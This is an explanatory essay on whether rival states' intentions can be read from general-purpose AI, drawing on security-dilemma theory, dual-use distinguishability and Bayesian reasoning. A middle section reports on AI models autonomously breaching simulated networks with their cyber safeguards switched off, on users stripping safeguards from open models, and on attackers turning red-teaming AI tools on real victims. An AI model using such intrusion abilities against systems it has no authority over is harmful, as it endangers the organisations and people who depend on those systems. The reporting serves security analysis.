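# Can a State's Intentions Be Read from Its General-Purpose AI?

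## What does it mean to read a state's intent from its capabilities?

General-purpose AI models can do many kinds of task, from drafting contracts and writing software to sorting satellite images. Businesses and armed forces can use the same models with little change, and both depend on the same chips, data centres and engineers. Governments can often see roughly how much AI a rival has, but the overlap between civilian and military AI makes it hard to tell what the rival means to do with it. Decades before large AI models existed, scholars of international relations were already arguing about how to infer a state's aims from what it builds.

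Suppose a defence ministry's satellites pick up a very large AI data centre being built in a rival country. Analysts can measure the halls, count the cooling units and estimate from the power lines how much compute (the chips and data centres that train and run AI models) the site will hold, but they cannot tell from the images what it will be used for. The rival's government says the site is commercial, which may well be true, but it would say so either way. Hickey (2024) points out in *The GPT Dilemma*, a paper on AI and international security, that compute set aside for climate modelling can equally run simulations for military planning.

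### Capability, use and intent

The minister's question conflates capability, use and intent. The data centre's capability is what it could do, its use is what its owners employ it for, and intent is what the state hopes to achieve. A ministry can know the capability and the use and still get the intent wrong.

Suppose an informant reveals that the rival's army runs AI models on the site. The ministry now knows one use of the models but still doesn't know the rival's intent, though it will be tempted to infer one. Nearly every country keeps an army, including countries with no wish to attack anyone. Hickey lists predictive maintenance, training and target recognition among AI's military applications. Better maintenance keeps fighter jets flying for both defence and attack.

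In *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*, the political scientist Robert Jervis (1978) collected cases in which military evidence was misleading about a state's intentions. France went on the attack in 1799, but on the account Jervis follows, its leaders wanted no new conquests. They thought that only quick victories could break up the coalition against them and keep the Republic safe, though they also wanted to keep their satellite regimes in Holland, Switzerland and Italy, so their aims were not purely defensive. Hitler built forts, and his foreign minister explained in 1936 that once they stood, the countries of Central Europe would see that France could not enter Germany and would rethink their foreign policies. An observer who judged by the hardware and the fighting would have thought that France wanted conquest and Germany only wanted to defend itself.

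Hickey discusses this gap only briefly. The paper starts from the worry that states cannot discern one another's intentions, but most of it is about telling civilian AI from military AI. That would help establish how a state uses its AI. A ministry with a complete log of every job in the data centre would still have to decide whether the army behind some of those jobs wants to hold ground or take it. Even a correct answer can go out of date, because a data centre can easily outlast the government that approved it and, as Jervis notes, leaders cannot bind their successors.

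### The security dilemma

A ministry that cannot tell what the data centre is for will be inclined to build something of its own as a precaution. Herz (1950), in *Idealist Internationalism and the Security Dilemma*, described the resulting security dilemma, in which steps one state takes for its own safety make others less safe, so they respond in kind. Groups with no authority above them worry about attack, and each gathers power to escape the power of the others. This makes the others less secure, so they prepare for the worst, which alarms the first group in turn. This can happen even when no group is aggressive.

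The Cambridge historian Herbert Butterfield, whose thinking on diplomacy Hall discusses in *History, Christianity and diplomacy*, approached the same problem through psychology. In *History and Human Relations* (1951), he argued that each side knows it means no harm but forgets that the other side cannot see into its mind and so can never have the same assurance.

Jervis gives an example of this from the US Senate. In 1949, Secretary of State Dean Acheson told senators that the NATO treaty was aimed only at aggressors, and that any nation that felt threatened by it should remember the Biblical line about the guilty fleeing when no man pursues. A government that thinks this way treats its rival's alarm as an admission of aggressive intent. Jervis argues that the alarm may be reasonable, because the means a state uses to protect itself can often be used to harm others. Britain needed a navy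 large enough to protect its shipping, but a navy of that size could also raid other countries' coasts and cut off their trade, whatever Britain intended.

Some arms build-ups are not misunderstandings, though, because some states do want what their neighbours have. Glaser's *Rational Theory of International Politics* (2010) allows for this by treating a state's motives, its military means and what it knows about its adversary's motives as separate variables. A security-seeking state wants only to be safe, while a greedy state wants gains at others' expense even when it is already safe. "Benign" and "hostile" are convenient shorthand for these two types, but a benign state can still do harm, as France did in 1799 when, by Jervis's account, it invaded other countries for the sake of its own security.

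A frightened state can be as dangerous as a greedy one, but the two call for different treatment. *Fear Factor* (Glaser, 2024) gives deterrence as the standard prescription for a greedy state: building up military advantages, showing resolve and trying to weaken the adversary. Against an insecure state, the same measures may increase the fear that makes it dangerous. Mistaking a greedy state for an insecure one is at least as harmful. Jervis blames British policy in the 1930s partly on sensitivity to the security dilemma. British leaders, with the First World War in mind, treated Hitler as a man with limited and legitimate grievances.

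Scholars disagree about whether governments reason like this. Mearsheimer objects in *Realists as Idealists* that Glaser's theory contradicts so much past behaviour by great powers that policy makers would have to change their thinking fundamentally before it could operate. Glaser's theory concerns what states *should* do, so a long record of states doing otherwise does not refute it. But that record does suggest that a ministry might ignore good evidence of benign intent.

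### Jervis's two variables

Jervis argues that the severity of the dilemma depends on two things, one of which is the offence-defence balance. Offence has the advantage when it is easier to destroy the other side's army and take its territory than to protect one's own. Jervis splits the balance into two questions. The first is whether a dollar spent on defence offsets a dollar spent on attack, which matters most for arms races. The second is whether a state does better by striking first with the forces it already has, which matters most in a crisis.

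The other variable is whether an observer can tell offensive arms and postures from defensive ones. Where the difference shows, security-seeking states can buy arms that threaten nobody and recognise one another by what they buy. They also get warning when a neighbour starts to buy something else. The two variables together give four situations:

| | Offence has the advantage | Defence has the advantage |
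|---|---|---|
| **Offensive and defensive arms look alike** | The most dangerous case. Security-seeking states buy the same arms as aggressors and have reason to strike first. Nearest example: Europe before 1914. | The dilemma operates, but more weakly. States can react slowly and may find policies they can all live with. Jervis thinks most of history comes closest to this. |
| **Observers can tell them apart** | No dilemma, but aggression can still pay. States get warning and must watch closely. Example: nuclear missiles on submarines that an enemy has become good at finding. | The safest case. Aggressors give themselves away by what they build. Example: nuclear missiles on submarines that nobody can find. |

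Europe before 1914 is hard to place among Jervis's four situations. Its leaders believed that attackers had the advantage, but the war showed that trenches and machine guns favored defenders. Jervis says that the safest of the four situations would have existed in the first decade of the twentieth century if decision makers had understood their own technology. That is hard to reconcile with his earlier claim that nobody could have separated offensive from defensive forces in Europe for most of the period since 1870. Either way, much of the danger came from what leaders believed about the weapons, and beliefs about AI are at least as unsettled.

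Delegates to the disarmament conferences between the world wars spent much of their time trying to distinguish offensive from defensive arms. The Spanish diplomat Salvador de Madariaga thought a weapon's classification depended on "which end of it you are looking at". France's foreign minister said that the only way to classify a weapon was to enquire into its owner's intentions, but that doesn't help someone trying to infer those intentions from the weapon. The best reply came from Sir John Simon, the British foreign secretary, who said that drawing a fine line might be impossible, but that all practical people knew many cases to fall on one side or the other. Jervis mostly agrees with Simon. A state cannot invade anyone with fixed forts, while heavy mobile guns are especially useful to a state that plans to invade. Many weapons fall in between, such as the anti-aircraft missiles that covered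 Egypt's attack on Israel in 1973.

Digital tools are hard to classify this way. States break into foreign computer networks to steal, to prepare an attack, or to find out what attack is coming. According to a Council on Foreign Relations essay on the "cybersecurity dilemma," several destructive operations needed no more access than a defensive intrusion would. A state that discovers a break-in therefore has to guess the intruder's purpose.

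General-purpose AI looks like another case where offence and defence are hard to tell apart, which puts it in the upper row of the table. Which column it belongs in is disputed. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) report warnings that advanced AI could help attackers invent biological weapons, or find the submarines and mobile launchers on which nuclear deterrence rests. They also report the reply of the political scientist James Fearon, who thinks countermeasures could defeat such efforts even if the attacker had superhuman AI. They themselves think that fear of a first strike could make states quick to attack in a crisis, even if the fear were unjustified.

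In the milder of the two upper situations, Jervis argues, an observer who can't infer a state's intent from the type of weapons it buys may still get a good clue from how much it spends on arms. Rendall and colleagues note that AI is harder to count than planes and missiles, and that assessments of what it can do are imprecise and often wrong. The ministry can count a data center's cooling units, but it has much less idea what the models inside will be able to do, or how many of them would be more than a security-seeking state needs.

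### Civilian or military comes first

Jervis's second variable applies to objects the observer already knows are weapons. The delegates disagreed about whether tanks were offensive, but they all knew that tanks were weapons. With a data centre, the ministry must first determine whether it is military before asking whether it is for attack or defence. Distinguishability is how easily an outsider can tell whether something is military. Hickey judges it to be relatively low for general-purpose models, though it varies across the stages from chips to finished system.

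Jervis says that seizing or developing transport facilities, such as railways and roads, alarms other states more when the facilities have no commercial value, because only a military reason is left. In 1906 the British dismissed a Russian protest about their activities in a district of Persia by the same reasoning: the area could matter to Russia only if Russia wished to attack the Indian frontier or put pressure on Britain. In such cases, observers infer a military purpose by ruling out a commercial one. They can rarely do this for an AI data centre, because a commercial explanation is nearly always available and often true.

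The answer may also be "both", since one building can serve a chatbot and an army planning staff in the same afternoon. The ministry must then ask about offence and defence separately for each job. Jervis hoped for advance warning because offensive weapons usually take a fair amount of time to procure and are hard to disguise. Converting a civilian capability to military use could shorten that time a good deal where the capability is a model that already exists, but it would not eliminate it. According to Hickey, conversion requires research for specific military tasks, testing, and joining the model to military hardware and existing defence systems. Some of that work takes time, and some of it may be visible.

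Uncertainty at this first step can set off a spiral by itself, before anyone has identified a weapon. Lupovici (2021), in *The dual-use security dilemma and the social construction of insecurity*, treats this as a distinct kind of security dilemma and adds the role of the people who interpret the threat. Officials and other speakers use arguments about insecurity to win support for measures against an opponent that holds a dual-use technology, one with both civilian and military applications. The opponent responds, and the response increases the insecurity. So when the satellite pictures are inconclusive, the minister's reading of the data centre may depend heavily on who in the capital argues most persuasively.

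### Two strengths of the claim

The claim that AI hides a state's intentions has a weak and a strong version, which are easy to confuse. The weak version is that AI capabilities alone are not enough to distinguish benign states from hostile ones. The minister could know the size of the data centre, the number of chips and the skill of the models, and still not know which kind of state built them. This is close to Hickey's position, and it allows that other kinds of evidence might distinguish them better.

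The strong version of the claim is that no contract, budget, speech, military doctrine or other observable evidence, alone or in combination, can distinguish one intention from another. *The Tragedy of Productivity* (2025), a paper on failures of coordination, comes near this view. It calls civilian and military AI research and development "completely inseparable" and says that verifying a limit on military AI alone would be impossible. This is strictly a claim about use, but if it were right, nobody could infer intent from use. However, the same passage describes civilian and military AI as identical technologies with "different deployment contexts", and outsiders can sometimes observe those contexts. For example, they may learn who signed the contract or which military base the cables run to.

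*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025), a study of devices that could check or restrict what AI chips do, is less pessimistic. It suggests that in many cases states may trust their intelligence agencies to find all the relevant military and other sensitive facilities, so nobody would need to inspect civilian compute, though it says some high-risk military uses may have no facility that is easy to detect. The suggestion about intelligence agencies is a guess, and again concerns use, but it counts against the idea that outsiders can see nothing.

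Whether the strong version is interesting depends on what "separate" means. If it means *prove*, the strong version is trivially true, since nobody can prove what any government will want in ten years, with or without AI. A more useful definition is that a sign separates the two kinds of state if a hostile one is appreciably more likely to show it than a benign one (the ratio of those two probabilities is the likelihood ratio). Under that definition the strong version is a bold claim, because one reliable sign of any sort would refute it. The weak version would be refuted only if something about the capabilities themselves separated hostile states from benign ones. Contracts, customers, spending, rhetoric and doctrine all have to be judged against both versions, and a sign that reveals only a military use is not enough for the minister to know what the rival wants.

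## Why is civilian AI so hard to tell from military AI?

Outsiders can see more at some stages of an AI model's development and use than at others. *The GPT Dilemma*, which Hickey published in July 2024 while at OpenAI, sorts these stages into four: the inputs, the capabilities of the trained model, the system that people build around it, and its deployment. It extends earlier work by Vaynman and Volpe, who compared whole technologies with one another, by rating how easily civilian and military AI can be told apart in the parts of each stage. The ratings are Hickey's reasoned judgements, and Hickey did not test how often real analysts guess right.

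### From inputs to deployment

Algorithms get the lowest rating, "very low". Everyone in the field knows the broad principles and companies keep the details secret, so an outsider has little evidence to judge by. Hickey also discusses a model's weights here, the numbers set during training. They fit into fairly small files, so a company could hand a model to an army, or a spy could steal one, without leaving much trace.

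Data rates "low" as a way to tell civilian AI from military AI. Developers first train a model on huge general collections, including text from the internet, that would suit almost any purpose. The smaller datasets they later use to fit the model to a particular task reveal more. A set of satellite pictures with missile launchers marked would be hard to explain as civilian, but an outsider would have to get hold of it first.

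Civilian and military compute are slightly easier to tell apart, at "low to medium", because compute is physical. Only one company, ASML, makes the extreme ultraviolet machines that print the most advanced chips, and it has few customers. Training a leading model also uses a lot of power and water and gives off heat, which satellites and other sensors can detect. Observers may therefore be able to tell that a state is training a large model, but they can tell much less about its purpose, since the same chips are used for phones, games and banks. Hickey thinks it helps somewhat that armies in the field need durable, secure and reliable chips more than fast ones.

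Hickey does not rate skilled labour separately, noting only that all three inputs need it and that a state which hires the necessary workers while buying a lot of advanced compute may be building large models. Hiring may therefore show that a state is making AI, but it probably doesn't show whether that AI is military, since an engineer who can adapt a model for a bank can probably adapt one for an air force. Military specialists, such as people who know how to connect software to a missile battery, should be stronger evidence, but the state is likely to employ them already, whatever it plans to do with AI.

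Hickey describes how the distinguishability of a trained model's capabilities changes, rather than giving it a fixed rating. It falls as models become more general and learn more about sensitive fields. For example, businesses want models that can plan for the long term and anticipate what rivals may do, and military strategy requires the same abilities. Distinguishability falls further when nobody is sure what a model can do. A missile has a known range, but testers have to discover a model's abilities by trying it out, and armed forces mostly do that in secret.

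The system stage has three rated parts: software, hardware and the "information environment", meaning how cheaply people can produce and analyse information. Software rates "medium". Whether it is civilian or military depends on who is using it. An outsider can sometimes work that out from context, but a customer service chatbot can also be used for psychological operations. Companies that host their own models can watch for misuse and block it. They can't do this with an open model, whose weights anyone can download, because users can remove the safeguards.

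Military hardware is the only part rated "high". Weapons do a small number of things, cost a lot to repurpose, and must be tested and deployed where other states can watch. Hickey's example is Aegis, an American missile defence system that works against short- and medium-range missiles but poorly against longer-range ones. In 2009, according to Hickey, Vladimir Putin supported an American plan to deploy Aegis in the Black Sea because it would do little against Russian missiles. Because the system was so limited, the United States could use it to show that it was worried about Iran. A general model might learn to track long-range missiles as well, which would make that signal less clear, but hitting them would probably still take different hardware.

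At deployment, how easily military AI can be told from civilian AI depends largely on how specialised the military version is. A drone has to navigate using a small onboard computer and cannot wait for an answer from a distant data centre, so its software differs a good deal from an office assistant's. Hickey doubts that the difference will last in military planning or weapons development, where a delay of a few seconds hardly matters.

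The other consideration is spillover, which Hickey expresses as a ratio. If civilian models improve by *x* per cent and military capability improves by *y* per cent as a result, a *y/x* close to one means that civilian progress raises military capability almost equally, and outsiders can no longer separate the two. In 2024, Hickey judged the ratio to be low because models were too unreliable for many military jobs. Most AI companies also earned their money from civilian customers, whereas the early chip maker Fairchild Semiconductor had earned up to 95 per cent of its revenue from the military or NASA.

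Hickey adds that the inputs are the hardest part to read but also the least threatening, since nobody can attack a neighbour with a training set. If AI capabilities became easier to read as they became more dangerous at every stage, a watchful state would usually get some warning.

### Why conversion leaves so little to see

Fine-tuning weakens that reassurance. The first round of training gives a model its broad knowledge and needs enormous amounts of data and compute, but fine-tuning can then adapt it with far less data. In Hickey's example, a model that can already recognise objects in pictures might learn to spot an adversary's missiles on the move after further training on satellite and sensor data.

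A state can finish the expensive and visible work on an AI model before it has to decide on a military purpose. It can build the data centre, train the model and sell it to businesses for years with only civilian aims, then convert a copy for military use. The conversion requires no new building and no large purchase of chips.

Suppose a retailer uses a general model to forecast demand, plan lorry routes and warn of late deliveries. The army takes a copy and has engineers fine-tune it for military supply, a switch that Hickey mentions in passing. This is roughly what would change:

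| | What changes | What an outsider could see |
|---|---|---|
| **Model** | Engineers adjust the weights of a copy | Nothing |
| **Data** | Fuel, ammunition and spare parts replace groceries | Nothing without access to the data, which would give the use away at once |
| **Compute** | One modest training job, then everyday running on existing servers | Very little |
| **People** | Supply officers join the engineers | Perhaps a job advert or a contract notice |
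| **Connections** | The model draws on army stock records and military networks | Possibly some new equipment at bases |
| **Lorries and depots** | Better timetables and fewer shortages | The movements, but not the software behind them |

The data is the most revealing evidence, but it is also what outsiders are least likely to see. Lorries are easy to watch, but an army moves lorries anyway. A build-up of fuel and shells near a border would be just as alarming if clerks had planned it on paper.

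An army's own habits may slow the conversion of civilian AI to military use more than the technology does. Any conversion needs testing, and Hickey points out that staff also have to learn new ways of working. Exercises with the new system might be visible. But a peacetime army can test and train without hurry, so the delay gives warning only if someone notices the preparations.

Sometimes conversion needs no fine-tuning and little more than a different target. Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*, reported that attackers had taken AI software meant for red teaming, in which an organisation tests its defences by having them attacked, and used it on real victims. They ran it on cheap open models or on illegally resold access to other companies' models. The report's source, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, does not suggest that the attackers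 were armies, and says that none of the weaknesses they exploited were new.

### A hacking ability that nobody ordered

In all these cases somebody decides to put a civilian tool to another use. But in April 2026 the American developer Anthropic described a general-purpose model, Claude Mythos Preview, that had become very good at breaking into software as a by-product of general improvement.

Anthropic (2026) said that Mythos had found thousands of serious vulnerabilities, including some in every major operating system and web browser. The company called this skill "a direct result of that broader capability", since a model that understands complex software well enough to modify it can also find its flaws. It also said that it had not originally trained Mythos for security purposes (SiliconANGLE, *Anthropic debuts Project Glasswing*, 2026).

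The order of events in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), its technical account of the model, fits this explanation. Early signs during training pointed to very strong general abilities. Staff began using a first version widely on 24 February, and Anthropic's tests showed a leap in hacking skill, including the ability to find and exploit unknown flaws without human help. The *System Card* calls these capabilities "inherently dual-use", and Anthropic limited access to a group of partners working on defence.

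Only Anthropic knows exactly what went into the training, so outsiders have to take some of this on trust, and an accidental hacking ability sounds better than a deliberate one. "Not originally trained for security" also doesn't rule out some security material among the programming exercises. The explanation is still plausible, because looking for flaws is an ordinary part of programming, and a model that became an excellent programmer would probably become good at finding them too.

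OpenAI's general models have since reached a similar point. In September the company released GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* presents as leading in science, professional work and software engineering as well as cybersecurity. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) describes it as the most capable model the company had broadly deployed and its first to reach the "Critical" level of cyber capability. With the right tools and access, a model at that level can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. A mass-market product therefore has a serious offensive capability, though this does not establish how GPT-6 Astra acquired it.

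The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, measured how far the skill goes by letting models loose on simulated company networks. Progress had been quick. In AISI's assessment of Mythos, the institute recalled that two years earlier the best models could barely complete beginner-level tasks. In April, Mythos Preview became the first model to get through a simulated attack on a small, weakly defended network. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) then reported results from a much harder network with stronger security and no deliberately planted way in. The figures come from Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*:

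| Model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 that finished | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (older) | None | | |

The institute had spent five months designing, building and securing the network. GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50.

The conditions favoured the models. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) notes that no security team was watching, a setup error gave the model a head start, and the testers had switched off its cyber safeguards. A member of the public could not expect the same results against a real company. A state with its own models could switch off the safeguards too, so their absence matters less than the absence of defenders, which a military target would presumably have.

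A government may therefore acquire a capable hacking tool simply because its companies have built good programming models. Rivals can't tell from the tool whether anyone wanted a weapon. The government's own account wouldn't settle the question, because a government that had wanted a weapon all along could give the same explanation as Anthropic.

Hacking is also an exception to the reassuring pattern in Hickey's ratings. A model can do damage from a server without being built into a missile or a drone, so it can be fully dangerous before it reaches the stage at which outsiders can tell what it is for.

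### What has changed since 2024

Hickey wrote that the models of the time were "very limited in their ability to inflict harm". That is no longer true of hacking. The low spillover ratio also looks out of date for hacking, because progress in programming seems to carry over almost directly to breaking into networks, though nobody has measured this as a ratio. The old estimate may still be about right for weapons that depend on hardware.

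Hickey also assumed that all companies producing frontier models, meaning the most advanced ones, were American, and found this somewhat reassuring because their safeguards put some limits on military use. *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape*, an analysis published by the think tank IAPS after Mythos appeared, cites an estimate that Chinese models are seven months behind. Hickey's statement might still be literally true if only the very best models count as frontier. But it is no longer reassuring, because a seven-month lag gives American companies very little control over what other states' armed forces can use.

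Open models add to the difficulty because a state can download one and adapt it without any company knowing. AISI found that their lag behind closed models in cyber skills was shorter than the six to ten months it had measured in 2025. It cautioned that this did not predict whether open models would match the more recent jumps by Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, so the gap may have widened again.

Hickey also expected militaries to use mostly older types of chip, even after adopting large general models. If that were true for all military uses, analysts could treat a stockpile of the newest chips as a mainly civilian sign. There is indirect evidence against it. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals*, the US National Security Agency, an intelligence agency within the Department of Defense, is reportedly using Mythos Preview, which presumably runs on advanced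 chips in a data centre. Hickey did note that military research and the processing of surveillance data could use off-the-shelf chips. The assumption may well be sound for drones and missiles, where size, power and toughness matter, but it is little help with the work that armed forces do in data centres. For that work, "low" seems a fairer rating for compute than "low to medium".

### Are the two really inseparable?

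*The Tragedy of Productivity*, a working paper, calls civilian and military AI "completely inseparable" and lists this as one of eight ways in which AI is harder to control than the weapons covered by successful arms agreements. Much of the evidence above supports the claim. Nobody can sort algorithms, general training data or programming skill into civilian and military categories, and the Mythos case suggests that even developers may not know which category a new model belongs in until they test it.

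The paper's main case suggests otherwise, though. It describes how Russia and Ukraine went from sending dozens of drones to thousands a month within two years, despite international talks about such weapons. That is decent evidence that competition can overwhelm restraint. But if observers can count the drones each side sends, they can evidently recognise military drones.

Hickey's "high" rating for hardware makes sense because AI that guides a missile needs a missile, sensors to find the target, and a command system to pass on the order. Few civilians buy such things, and states have long experience watching for them. An army that used AI only through such equipment would be about as visible as it was before it adopted AI.

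Hardware reveals less about the AI inside it. Hickey concedes that inspectors would struggle to confirm which model a weapon was running, since its owner can easily change the software. An outsider might count every launcher correctly and still miss an update that made them far more accurate. Some of the most important uses, including hacking, much intelligence analysis and weapons research, have no distinctive hardware. Hickey names scientific, engineering and military research as areas where civilian and military models are likely to be similar.

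So "completely inseparable" is too strong for AI as a whole, but close to right for work done entirely on computers. How much that matters depends on how much of a country's military strength comes from such work, a share that is probably growing.

AI may also help intelligence agencies monitor other states. They collect more satellite images and sensor readings than their analysts can get through, and Hickey expects general models to pick out the important ones. The same models make convincing fakes easier to produce, which is one reason the information environment gets only a "medium" rating. Hickey leaves open which effect will be stronger. Combining several kinds of sensor should help the agencies, because a state that wanted to hide a missile unit would have to fool all the sensors at once.

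## How much can an observer learn from a sign that friendly and hostile states both show?

More satellites and better image analysis would show the ministry more of what its rival is doing, but most of it would be things that any large modern state might do. A peaceful rival and one planning a war would both build data centres, hire engineers and let their armies use AI models. An observer can usually learn something from such signs, but often much less than it seems. Probability theory offers a simple way to work out how much.

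### Bayes' rule in odds form

Bayes' rule describes how new evidence should change a belief. *Theorem for Prediction*, an article for CIA analysts, gives it in the short form R = P × L.

P is the prior odds, the odds of hostility that an observer assigns to the rival before seeing the new evidence. A ministry that puts the chance of hostility at 20% has prior odds of 20 to 80, or 0.25. L is the likelihood ratio, the sign's probability in a hostile state divided by its probability in a benign one. R is the revised odds, and R / (1 + R) is the revised probability of hostility.

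The rule suits the ministry because it compares two hypotheses. In *Bayes' Theorem for Intelligence Analysis*, Zlotnick applied it to warning of war, where analysts weigh an imminent attack against no attack, and used Pearl Harbor and the 1950 invasion of South Korea as examples. Zlotnick suggested testing the rule on old crises, using only the evidence analysts had before they knew the outcome.

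Suppose, purely for illustration, that 95% of hostile states would build a data centre on this scale, and that 90% of benign ones would too, because both want the commercial returns. The likelihood ratio is 95/90, or about 1.06. Multiplying the prior odds of 0.25 by 1.06 gives revised odds of about 0.26, so the pictures raise the ministry's estimate of the probability that the state is hostile from 20% to 21%.

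Counting gives the same answer. Of 1,000 imaginary rivals, 200 are hostile and 800 are benign. If 190 of the hostile states and 720 of the benign ones build, then 190 of the 910 builders, or about 21%, are hostile.

Now suppose the ministry sees the rival's army rehearse the capture of a port, with an AI model planning the supplies. Say 60% of hostile states hold such exercises, and 20% of benign ones do, perhaps because they might have to retake a port from an invader. The ratio is 3, the revised odds of hostility are 0.75, and the chance rises to 43%. That is a big change, although the rival is still more likely to be benign than hostile.

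Hostile states know that others watch their exercises. If they hide the rehearsals half the time, for instance by running them on a simulator, only 30% of hostile states show the sign and the ratio drops to 1.5. Seeing a rehearsal then raises the ministry's estimate of the chance of hostility only to 27%, because benign states account for a larger share of the visible rehearsals. Seeing no rehearsal also becomes less reassuring, lowering the estimate only to 18%, compared with 11% if nobody hid anything.

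Concealment weakens the sign only because hostile states conceal more than benign ones. If benign states also hid half their rehearsals, the percentages would be 30 for hostile states and 10 for benign ones, and the ratio would be 3 again. The ministry would see fewer rehearsals but could learn as much from each one.

The starting belief matters a great deal too. Here are the same signs for three analysts who begin in different places:

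| Chance of hostility beforehand | After seeing the data centre | After seeing a rehearsal | After seeing a rehearsal, if hostile states hide half of theirs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5% | 14% | 7% |
| 20% | 21% | 43% | 27% |
| 60% | 61% | 82% | 69% |

The data centre doesn't settle the argument between the first analyst and the third, because they disagree about the prior. Each may still feel that the pictures prove them right.

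No formula supplies that prior. In *War and Chance*, Friedman (2019) argues that foreign policy officials often avoid assessing uncertainty because they think such judgements are too subjective to be useful, and that their decisions suffer for it. Friedman thinks analysts can make useful estimates anyway. An analyst might start with how often states in the rival's position have attacked a neighbour, then adjust for what they know about the rival. Stating the estimate as a number, such as 20%, at least lets others dispute it, which they couldn't do if the analyst reported only a feeling of unease.

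The likelihoods are hard to estimate as well. *Bayesian Analysis for Intelligence* reports that CIA analysts applied Bayes' rule to three problems and had reservations about where it could be used. They found the results least satisfying for the Middle East, the most complex of the three. For AI, analysts don't even have a decent historical record to count from. The rule is still useful without good numbers, because it makes analysts ask how often a *benign* state would do the same thing.

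### When a sign should change nothing

If hostile and benign states were equally likely to build the data centre, L would be exactly 1 and the ministry should not change its estimate of the chance that the rival is hostile. This is easy to forget in a meeting. Someone says that nobody can tell what the site is for, and someone else replies that it could therefore be for war. The group's estimate can then rise from 20% to 40% even though nobody has learned anything about the rival's aims.

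The ministry's ignorance about the site is not evidence against the rival. *Analysis of Competing Hypotheses* sets out a method for intelligence analysts that guards against this mistake. Analysts list their evidence and compare it with each hypothesis, then delete any that has no diagnostic value, meaning that it does not help them choose between the hypotheses. They would delete a data centre that friendly and hostile states would both build, however large it is.

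The ministry can also use Bayes' rule to check its own reasoning. *A Theorem on Bayesian Updating* explains that people who follow the rule cannot expect new information to move their beliefs in a particular direction. The average of their possible later beliefs, weighted by how likely each is, equals their current belief. In the example, the ministry has a 91% chance of seeing a build-out and raising its estimate to about 21%, and a 9% chance of seeing none and lowering it to 11%. The weighted average is 20%, which is its current estimate.

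If a large site counts slightly against the rival, the lack of one has to count in its favour. Some officials would instead be more alarmed whatever the satellites found, because they would take a large site as preparation for war and an empty field as proof that the rival was hiding one.

The data centre can still matter to the ministry, because how worried it should be depends on how much damage a hostile rival could do as well as on how likely the rival is to be hostile. Suppose the new site would triple that damage. The expected harm (the probability of hostility multiplied by the damage) would then triple too, even though the probability stays at 20%.

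Alarm about a sign that friendly and hostile states both show therefore has to come from the prior belief that the rival is hostile or from the size of the possible harm. The possible harm is a good reason to protect networks and power stations, whatever the rival's intentions, but not to accuse the rival of planning an attack. If the alarm comes from the prior belief, officials ought to defend that belief, perhaps by pointing to past invasions, rather than cite a data centre as evidence.

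An observer may learn more from a more exact description of the same site. Friendly and hostile states are about equally likely to build "a large AI data centre", so the likelihood ratio for that sign is near one. The ratio is probably further from one for "a large AI data centre with no paying customers, inside an army base", since fewer friendly states would build one.

### Pooling and separating

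Likelihood ratios depend on what each type of state chooses to do, and states choose knowing that others are watching. Game theorists say that two types *pool* when they act alike and *separate* when they act differently. An observer can identify a state's type from its act if the types fully separate, but learns nothing about it if they pool.

Kydd (2000), in *Trust, Reassurance, and Cooperation*, developed a theory of when states can reassure each other. Yoder and Haynes (2020), in *Signaling Under the Security Dilemma*, present Kydd's model as a game in which two states each choose whether to cooperate or to "defect", which means to compete or take advantage. Each state knows its own type but not the other's. The payoffs are:

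| Outcome for a state | If it is benign | If it is hostile |
|---|---|---|
| Both states cooperate | 2 | 1 |
| It exploits a state that cooperates | 1 | 2 |
| Both defect | 0 | 0 |
| It cooperates and the other exploits it | −1 | −1 |

A benign state would rather cooperate with a cooperative partner than defect against it, while a hostile state would rather defect. In a single round, a hostile state always defects. Suppose a benign state believes with probability *t* that the other state is benign and will cooperate. Its expected payoff is 2*t* − (1 − *t*) from cooperating and *t* from defecting, so it should cooperate if *t* is at least one half.

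That threshold depends on the size of the possible harm. If the loss from being exploited were 9 instead of 1, the benign state would need *t* to be at least 0.9 to cooperate. A ministry that was 80% sure of its rival in both cases should cooperate when the loss is 1 and refuse when it is 9.

In the full game, the states play two rounds, and the stakes can be lower or higher in the first than in the second. When trust is high and the first-round stakes are low, both types cooperate at first, but hostile states do so in order to cheat in the second round, when more is at stake. When trust is low and the first-round stakes are high, both types defect, because benign states are afraid to risk cooperating. In both cases the types pool, meaning that they act alike, so an observer can't tell them apart by what they do in the first round.

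An observer can tell benign states from hostile ones when trust is low and the first-round stakes are moderate, because a benign state will risk cooperating but a hostile one won't give up the immediate gain to do so. If trust and stakes are both low, hostile states sometimes cooperate too, so cooperation is only weak evidence of benign intent. Similarly, a rehearsal is weak evidence of hostility when hostile states hide half of their rehearsals.

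A hostile state can pool with friendly ones on data centres without the deceit that pooling on cooperation involves in this game. It wants a commercial AI industry for the same reasons as every other state, and the military uses are an additional benefit. This kind of pooling is hard to break because the ministry has no deception to detect.

### Several signs with one cause

The ministry will usually have more than one sign, and it can multiply their ratios if the signs are independent, meaning that within each type of state one sign makes the others no more likely. Suppose it lists five: new data centres, large chip purchases, subsidies, scholarships for engineers, and speeches about leading the world in AI. If each has a ratio of 1.5, the combined ratio is about 7.6, and the chance of hostility rises from 20% to 65%.

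Treating the five signs as independent evidence would be a serious mistake if one cabinet decision produced them all. Suppose that 60% of hostile states and 40% of benign ones launch a national AI programme, and that every such programme brings all five signs, which never appear otherwise. The likelihood ratio is then 1.5 for any one sign and also 1.5 for all five together. Once the ministry has seen the data centres, it can predict the speeches, so it learns nothing new from them. If it started with a 20% probability that the state was hostile, it should raise that to 27% after seeing all five signs.

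Signs are rarely completely independent or redundant. For each new sign, the ministry should ask how much more likely it is in a hostile state than in a benign one, *given the signs it has already counted*. A military contract might still be informative after the ministry has learned of a national programme, because many countries with such programmes would not sign that contract.

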